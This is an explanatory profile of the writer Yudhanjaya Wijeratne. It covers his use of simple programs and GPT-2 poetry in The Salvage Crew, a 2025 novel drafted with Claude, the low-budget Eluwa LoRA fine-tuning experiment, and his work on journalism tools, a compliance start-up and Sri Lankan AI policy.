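In 2020 Slate published "The State Machine", about bureaucracy, identity and the systems that govern people's lives, and Wired published "Work Ethics", about the gig economy and working alongside machines. He also contributes to Witness, an open-source fictional city that the SciFi Economics Lab uses to test alternative economic systems. Witness has led to a card game in which players govern very different societies through a series of crises.

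### How programs helped to write *The Salvage Crew*

HarperCollins India officially sold *The Inhuman Race* only in South Asia. An American publisher, Aethon Books, published *The Salvage Crew* in October 2020, and Nathan Fillion, the star of the television series *Firefly*, read the audiobook. Wijeratne calls the novel a watershed in his career and says it was an Audible and Washington Post bestseller. The entertainment site Polygon named it one of the best science fiction and fantasy books of the year.

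The narrator is a human mind turned machine, which SF Encyclopedia's *Wijeratne, Yudhanjaya* (2022) describes as a foulmouthed "Brain in a Box". It oversees three people salvaging an abandoned UN starship on a remote planet. A rival crew is closing in, and the planet turns out to be inhabited. Much of the book is about whether minds with almost nothing in common can understand each other. For the first exchange with an alien, Wijeratne borrowed from two researchers who assumed that any two societies able to make contact would both know arithmetic and the periodic table.

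Wijeratne first wanted to build an engine that could simulate characters and a world in enough detail to generate stories, as games such as *Dwarf Fortress* do. He says in the *Foreword to The Salvage Crew* that he gave up after a few months but kept some of the parts. For the planet, he modified a generator by a programmer called Zarkonnen. The weather came from a Markov chain, a list of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. If it is raining, the program might give a 60 percent chance of more rain, 30 percent of a thunderstorm and 10 percent of clear skies, and then roll a digital die. This stops the weather from jumping about at random. Another chain governed the characters' moods, and further programs produced new characters and events.

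In January 2021, he told The Creative Penn, a podcast for writers, how he used the results. One program generated snow, another generated an imminent attack on the crew, and a third gave an attacker adaptive camouflage. He reasoned that the crew would be terrified because they couldn't see what was coming, and he wrote the scene. He wrote all the prose in the book, but did not decide when two of the crew, Milo and Anna, fought. Most of these programs do not learn anything, and he is reluctant to call the weather system AI.

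A program did produce the words of the poetry. Wijeratne used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He fine-tuned it, meaning he trained it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. An early version trained on out-of-copyright English verse repeatedly generated references to God. For the novel, he trained it on translations of Tang dynasty poets, chiefly Li Bai and Du Fu.

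He began by treating the model as a poet in its own right. He named it OSUN and gave it an Instagram account, @osunpoet, with a script that liked and commented on posts, followed other users, and unfollowed them within three days if they did not follow back. He arranged the poems and made the images by hand. The account gained a small following, and some followers told it that the poems were meaningful. He thought the poems were at least as good as most poetry on Instagram.

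The early poems are less impressive than they look. In 2019 Wijeratne chose six of the program's first ten attempts for an article, deleted no more than two lines from each, and wrote that he was surprised how few "rote phrases" there were. But at least two of the six, "Endless Yearning I" and "The Hard Road", are almost word for word copies of the American poet Witter Bynner's 1929 translations of Li Bai. The main change in the first is that the city of Changan has become "Baok Sha". Models trained on a small set of texts often memorise some of them, which seems to have happened here.

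Wijeratne took a more hands-on approach to editing the poems in the novel. He says he sifted through more than 800 (thousands, in other accounts), stitched lines together and changed a few words. He wanted verse that served the story but still sounded slightly off, as a machine's might. GPT-2 suited this because a poem that did not quite make sense could pass as part of the narrator's character.

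OSUN also shares credit with the physicist and poet Samuel Peralta for the collection *Sonnet for the Subconscious War*. Peralta runs the Lunar Codex, a project to archive art on the Moon, and put the book aboard the Peregrine lander. Peregrine lost propellant after its launch in January 2024 and burned up in Earth's atmosphere without reaching the Moon. Wijeratne says the poems went to the Moon, and another copy may have arrived, because Peralta has sent archives on other spacecraft.

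### Is it cheating?

The Creative Penn's host suggested to Wijeratne that some people would call this cheating. He replied that it had been more work than simply writing a book. Not counting the time he spent building the programs, the draft took him "three joyous months", compared with the year or more he usually needs to think about and plan a book.

His main defence is a comparison with chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which each player uses a computer. Wijeratne says that amateurs who worked well with an engine could then match grandmasters, and he hopes that such partnerships will let more people write well. But novelists, unlike chess players, don't agree on what counts as winning. Chess engines have also since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves on them, so the example could equally suggest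 that such partnerships are temporary.

One commenter on the podcast's website objected that a typewriter or word processor helps writers get what is in their heads onto the page, while a model trained on other people's work mixes in their voices. The commenter argued that this could make everyone's writing more alike, and that new writers might never develop a voice of their own. The objection applies more strongly to programs that write the prose than to *The Salvage Crew*, where it applies only weakly because one character speaks in borrowed verse and Wijeratne made the rest from prompts about snow and ambushes. In *AI*, Ganley (2025), who heads the Society of Authors, makes a similar allowance for limited uses. She describes AI as a virtual collaborator when writers use it for creative prompts, research or administration.

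Wijeratne has a weaker case on copyright. He told the podcast that he had used only poets who had been dead since the fifth century. They lived in the eighth, and he used English translations, which can have their own copyrights. He also said that OpenAI had built its training data from pages linked on Reddit, which he called "a lot of copyright violations", and that he didn't dare touch that text. But fine-tuning leaves a model's earlier training in place, so OSUN still relied on that text. He and the host agreed that authors should be able to license their books for training and get a share of the income.

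### The 2025 experiment

In 2021 Wijeratne thought that the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, looked like a "dead end" because training the larger models cost so much. He tried a later model for Google's Wordcraft workshop, which published his story "Worrying over Potatoes" in 2022. He thought the model's writing was amateurish and became disjointed once a story was too long for its memory. He told people who asked at literary festivals that AI could not write a novel.

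He changed his answer in the spring of 2025. For *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?* (2025), he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model for a novel about a writer who moves to the mountains and a local official who suspects him of growing cannabis. It produced an outline and then, mostly in response to one-sentence requests, more than 50,000 words. Wijeratne disliked the ending and thought the tone shifted abruptly. He still judged it a decent first draft, better than his own first attempt at *Numbercaste*, and thought a good writer could polish it into a six out of ten. He had not expected this until 2027 or 2028.

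By the tenth chapter he was also bored, and felt he had become "a glorified copy-paste function". Claude was making all the small decisions that he enjoys. With *The Salvage Crew*, the programs had given him odd facts and he had to find the story in them, which may explain why he had so much more fun. Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) propose in *Beyond chat* that relying solely on chat interfaces makes writers less involved in their work, which fits his experience.

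In *Pilgrim Machines*, the sequel to *The Salvage Crew*, Wijeratne used AI for a character called the Stranger, who doesn't properly understand how to communicate in English. But he says he won't let a model write his novels. He objects that companies trained the models on stolen books, and he compares using one to employing a burglar who gained his skills by robbing your house. He also enjoys doing the writing himself.

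He is less worried about the effect on readers. He told Alphonsus, in *Bringing a familiar flavour to sci-fi*, that if people flood the market with "templated garbage", good writers will eventually stand out. That may be true of writers who are already well known. His own career began with Amazon rankings and a handful of early reviews, and a flood of such books would make it harder for an unknown author to start that way now.

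### Later books, a shared prize and a pen name

The books in the *Salvage Crew* series share a universe in which uploaded minds can travel between stars at the speed of light, but each book stands alone. In *Pilgrim Machines* (September 2024), a ship heads for the centre of the galaxy to find out what is there. Wijeratne admits that it drew less attention than the first book. *Choir of Hatred* (April 2025) follows a company of mercenaries who officially work as caterers. He calls it a "Marmite book" that readers will either love or hate.

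He went to a Sri Lankan publisher for his fiction about Sri Lanka. Ameena Hussein, of the Colombo press Perera Hussein, kept asking him for a "very Sri Lankan" book. The result was *The Wretched and the Damned*, in which revolutionaries with superpowers try to bring down a corrupt ruling family by wrecking the economy. It has at least eight first-person narrators, partly because people advise new writers against using more than one. The title plays on *The Wretched of the Earth*, Frantz Fanon's book about colonialism.

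Wijeratne says he began the novel in 2020, two years before Sri Lanka's economy collapsed. On his page about the book, he claims that the collapse came "in nearly the exact way" he had expected. But in his foreword, he recalls being caught in the crowd that stormed the president's residence in July 2022 and thinking that he had underestimated the collapse and written a milder one.

He thought the book would be impossible to sell abroad, so he sent it out by email a chapter at a time, until the newsletter service shut down after Elon Musk bought its owner, Twitter. He then entered the manuscript for the Gratiaen Prize, which the novelist Michael Ondaatje founded for Sri Lankan writing in English. It won the 2022 prize jointly with *Keeping Time*, a collection of stories by Chiranthi Rajapakse. Wijeratne's website dates the prize to 2023, probably because the judges announced the result in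 June of that year, and does not mention that he shared it.

Perera Hussein published the manuscript under its original title in June 2025. In 2024, it published *The Slow Sad Suicide of Rohan Wijeratne*, a collection of his stories from 2017 to 2022 that includes his first self-published story.

His list of novels has no title from 2026, perhaps partly because he also writes fantasy as Victor Konara, a pen name he discloses on his website. Pan Macmillan's *Tor UK conjures three-book cat fantasy deal* announces that its imprint Tor has bought three novels by Konara, starting with *A Sorcerer's Tail*, about a wizard turned into a cat who teams up with a dim knight called Gary. Erewhon Books has the North American rights. In early 2025 Wijeratne told Alphonsus to expect a fantasy novel about a cat in 2027.

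## What work has he done on AI since 2022, and what are his views on it?

In 2023 Wijeratne went back to fine-tuning, which he had used to make GPT-2 write verse. He and the Watchdog engineer Ishan Marikar wanted to see how much they could improve small language models on a tiny budget. They reported a total cost of about $40 in *Better Question-Answering Models on a Budget* (Wijeratne and Marikar, 2023).

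### The Eluwa models

After its first training, a language model continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning it on questions paired with good answers makes it much more likely to answer. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and this takes expensive hardware when a model has billions of them.

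Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, is much cheaper. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. To a matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B might then have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts only 0.4 percent as many numbers as W holds. BA can represent only fairly simple changes to W, but these are often enough.

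Wijeratne and Marikar applied LoRA to three of Meta's OPT models, with 1.3, 2.7 and 6.7 billion weights. Meta had released the OPT series in 2022 to try to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, and had trained it on 992 high-end Nvidia chips. Wijeratne and Marikar used Google Colab, a service that rents out computing time, and kept their models small enough to fit on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017.

They trained the models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 questions and answers that Stanford researchers had generated with an OpenAI model. They trained two versions of each model, one for 1,000 steps (about 32,000 examples at their settings) and one for two full passes through the data. They chose the name "Eluwa", the Sinhala word for goat, because other developers were naming their models after llamas, alpacas and vicuñas, and Sri Lanka has plenty of goats but no llamas.

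In the main test, they used 80 questions put together by the developers of another model, Vicuna. The questions included requests for explanations of subjects such as quantum computing, a declaration of love in the style of Shakespeare, and a history in which the Aztecs had driven off the Spanish. GPT-4, then one of the most capable models available, scored each answer from 1 to 10, for a maximum total of 800.

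They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, here a sample of Wikipedia articles. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The table compares the original OPT models with the Eluwa versions trained for two passes.

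| Weights | OPT score | Eluwa score | Gain | OPT perplexity | Eluwa perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 287 | 372 | 30% | 13.88 | 14.30 |
| 2.7 billion | 125 | 312 | 150% | 11.78 | 12.09 |
| 6.7 billion | 320 | 439 | 37% | 10.28 | 10.60 |

Wijeratne and Marikar summarise the gain as 30 to 50 percent. That fits the smallest and largest models but not the middle one, whose starting score looks unreliable. The original 2.7-billion-parameter model scored less than half as high as the smaller 1.3-billion one. They could not explain this, but noticed that the 2.7-billion model gave curt answers and was more likely to insult the user. The model also scored 0 for mathematics, which should be impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

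They also write that the 2.7-billion Eluwa did better than the original 6.7-billion OPT, but their own totals give it 312 points to the OPT model's 320. The smallest Eluwa did beat the 6.7-billion OPT, with 372, but 32 of the 85 points it gained came from the writing questions, on which the largest Eluwa did slightly worse than before. Wijeratne and Marikar suspected that the small model was regurgitating text. They found it answering questions with invented blog posts that included authors' biographies and Twitter details.

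GPT-4 may have given higher scores to some of these inventions, because it was instructed to judge relevance, coherence and informational value, with no mention of accuracy. All the models also made up a lot in their answers to coding, mathematics and estimation questions, such as how many snowflakes fall in a typical winter.

Perplexity rose by about 3 percent for each model, so they became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. This is unsurprising after training on questions and answers. The experiment is decent evidence that $40 could make a small model respond more like a chatbot, but not that it made the model more reliable.

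In a footnote, Wijeratne and Marikar say that they tried to make a Sinhala Alpaca with the same methods and failed. Other developers had already made Portuguese and Japanese versions. They give no reason for the failure, but the original models had probably been trained on very little Sinhala, and a small amount of extra training can't easily make up for that. *SinLlama* (2025) describes a more thorough attempt, in which a team trained Meta's Llama-3-8B model further to improve its Sinhala. The team included Nisansa de Silva, who had built the Facebook corpus with Wijeratne.

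### AskWatchdog and Dissect

Watchdog released AskWatchdog in May 2023. Wijeratne describes it as a search engine that uses a large language model to search Watchdog's archive and sources. In its announcement, Watchdog admitted that the tool might not have all the answers and promoted it as a way to find sources. This was sensible, because readers who have the source can check whether the model made something up.

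Wijeratne and Marikar also worked on Dissect, a tool for journalists and fact-checkers. A user pastes in a link, and the program picks out the text's claims, assumptions and sources, and the people and organisations it mentions. LIRNEasia, which tested the tool, describes it as a "first-in-line critical reader".

Dissect isn't designed to determine whether a claim is true. LIRNEasia explains that it therefore doesn't need the constant supply of new data that a program judging the day's news would need. A person makes that judgment instead, though the program can still do harm by missing the claim that most needs checking. In its announcement, LIRNEasia also promises users an overview of a page's "level of factual accuracy", which is inconsistent with leaving judgments of truth to a person.

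It is unclear how well Dissect handled Sinhala. LIRNEasia says Dissect stands out because it works with Sinhala websites, but later describes an app that reads English text, with Tamil and Bengali still in development. Dissect may have translated Sinhala pages into English first, or the Sinhala version may have been less finished than the announcement suggests.

LIRNEasia introduced a test version of Dissect at a workshop in Colombo in late 2023. Participants included journalists from the Daily Mirror, Mawbima and the Sunday Morning, and fact-checkers from FactCheck.lk and Citizen Fact Check. The Asia Foundation, an American development organisation, funded the project, and LIRNEasia planned to open the tool to the public in mid-2024. In December 2025, the newest entry in LIRNEasia's *Yudhanjaya Wijeratne Archives*, its page of posts about him, was the 2023 announcement, and the page had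 no test results. LIRNEasia may have published results elsewhere, but until they turn up there is no good evidence that Dissect saves fact-checkers time or finds the claims they would have picked out themselves.

### Dossiers

Wijeratne, Marikar and Nisal Periyapperuma also founded Dossiers, a company whose software helps financial institutions check who their customers are and comply with rules against money laundering. Wijeratne says the software was also for journalists.

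The idea came out of Watchdog. According to Echelon's *Finance Companies Know Their Customers Because Dossiers Reads The Obituaries* (2026), Periyapperuma had mapped the Sri Lankan government, from the cabinet down to state-owned companies, as a side project. He showed the map to people in finance, and a compliance officer asked to buy it as a spreadsheet. Compliance officers have to identify "politically exposed persons", whose public positions put them at greater risk of involvement in bribery. Transparency International's list for Sri Lanka was no longer online, and there was no other local source.

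Dossiers used AI to collect and organise information about high-risk customers from many sources. Wijeratne told the Daily FT (2024) that Watchdog had taught the founders where to find data in South Asia and "how structures of power work". The article, which reads much like a company announcement, gives no error rates. These matter because a program that confuses two people with the same name could cause trouble for an innocent customer.

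Wijeratne says Meta included Dossiers in its Llama Hall of Fame in 2024 for work with "locally fine-tuned AI models", but he is the only source for the award. "Locally" could mean that the company fine-tuned and ran the models on its own machines, which is possible because anyone can download Llama models. This would suit a business that handles bank customers' details, because it wouldn't have to send them to an outside AI company. The word could also just mean that the team did the work in Sri Lanka.

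Wijeratne dates his time at Dossiers from 2022 to 2025, while Echelon says the company was founded in late 2024. The business had started by April 2024, when the Daily FT wrote about it and called it new. Echelon may be giving the date of a later registration or relaunch, and Wijeratne may be counting early work done within Watchdog.

The company carried on without him. By June 2026 Periyapperuma was running it, and Echelon named six clients, mostly securities firms and finance companies. Investors had put in about $100,000, and Google had given it $350,000 in computing credits. Its software now also learns each customer's normal spending, flags unusual behaviour, and uses obituaries to work out who is related to whom. Echelon doesn't mention Wijeratne, so it is unclear how much of this he helped build.

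### The government committee

On 17 February 2025, the government's Information and Communication Technology Agency, ICTA (2025), announced a 13-member AI Advisory Committee that included him, listed as "Yudhanjaya Wijeyratne". The committee, chaired by Romesh Ranawana, was to guide AI policy, help carry out the national AI strategy and identify projects that would improve public services. Its remit also covered regulation, computing infrastructure, university courses and support for start-ups.

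The committee lasted a little over four months. On 24 June ICTA announced that it would dissolve the committee and temporarily take over its work (ICTA, *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech*, 2025). GovTech, a new state-owned company, would later carry out the projects, and a planned Digital Economy Authority would set policy. ICTA praised the committee and said the projects now needed executives and permanent staff. That explanation is reasonable, since 13 part-time advisers could hardly run a national programme, but ICTA would probably have said the same if it had simply wanted more control.

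Wijeratne says he has been working to make it easier for citizens to deal with the government through the Government Information Center, and to create Sinhala and Tamil datasets. ICTA lists both projects among the work that would continue, and describes the first as an "AI centered" information centre in three languages.

The datasets are for speech recognition and text-to-speech. They need recordings of people talking, matched to exact transcripts, so a text collection like Wijeratne's Facebook corpus can't replace them. Written Sinhala also has a different grammar from spoken Sinhala, so it is a poor guide to what a caller will say. If the work succeeds, people who can't read or type easily could ask the government a question aloud and get an answer in their own language.

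ICTA said it would hire advisers, including some from the old committee, but named none. Wijeratne's career summary describes his work in the present tense and does not mention that the committee was dissolved. He may have stayed on as an adviser, or the entry may be out of date. A March 2026 note on his current activities lists a set of stories inspired by Italo Calvino's *Invisible Cities* but no government work, which perhaps makes an active role then less likely.

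### The Open Society fellowship

Wijeratne also lists himself as a 2025 Open Society Fellow. Open Society Foundations, the philanthropic network founded by George Soros, chose 31 public intellectuals from seven cities, including Colombo, and gave each a $120,000 grant, according to its announcement, *Open Society Announces Fellowships for Public Intellectuals in Global South Cities*. The announcement describes five of the fellows' projects as examples, but not his. Wickrama Adittiya (2025), in *‘We need to go to the sources of history’*, counts four Sri Lankans in the group but names only Uthpala Wijesuriya, a law student. Wijeratne does not say what his fellowship is about, and it may not be AI, since the projects in the announcement range from sacred sites to Nigerian markets.

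### His views on AI

Wijeratne's firmest public opinion on AI is his objection to training it on stolen books. He has also welcomed models that ordinary people can afford to run. In the Eluwa paper, he and Marikar call it "a monumental achievement" that Stanford's Alpaca and methods for shrinking models had brought GPT-3's abilities to consumer hardware.

This enthusiasm is about cost and access. It isn't a position on whether Sri Lanka should depend on foreign AI, though others have taken one. In 2026 the Sri Lankan news outlet Ada Derana reported a statement in favour of a locally built Sinhala model, on the grounds that relying on foreign systems is a "structural risk" because companies in the United States or China control the models, their training data and safety rules, and can switch them off.

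Downloadable models like those Wijeratne has used would remove part of that risk. The owner of a copy running on a computer in Colombo can fine-tune it, and nobody else can switch it off. But Meta still chose the training data for OPT and Llama, including how much Sinhala to include. The failed Sinhala Alpaca suggests how much that choice can matter.

Wijeratne describes practical policy aims, such as better access to government services and more data in Sinhala and Tamil. He says he has been "circling" the dataset work for a while, which fits his research since LIRNEasia. It isn't clear from these aims how strictly he thinks governments should regulate AI, or how dangerous he expects more advanced systems to be.
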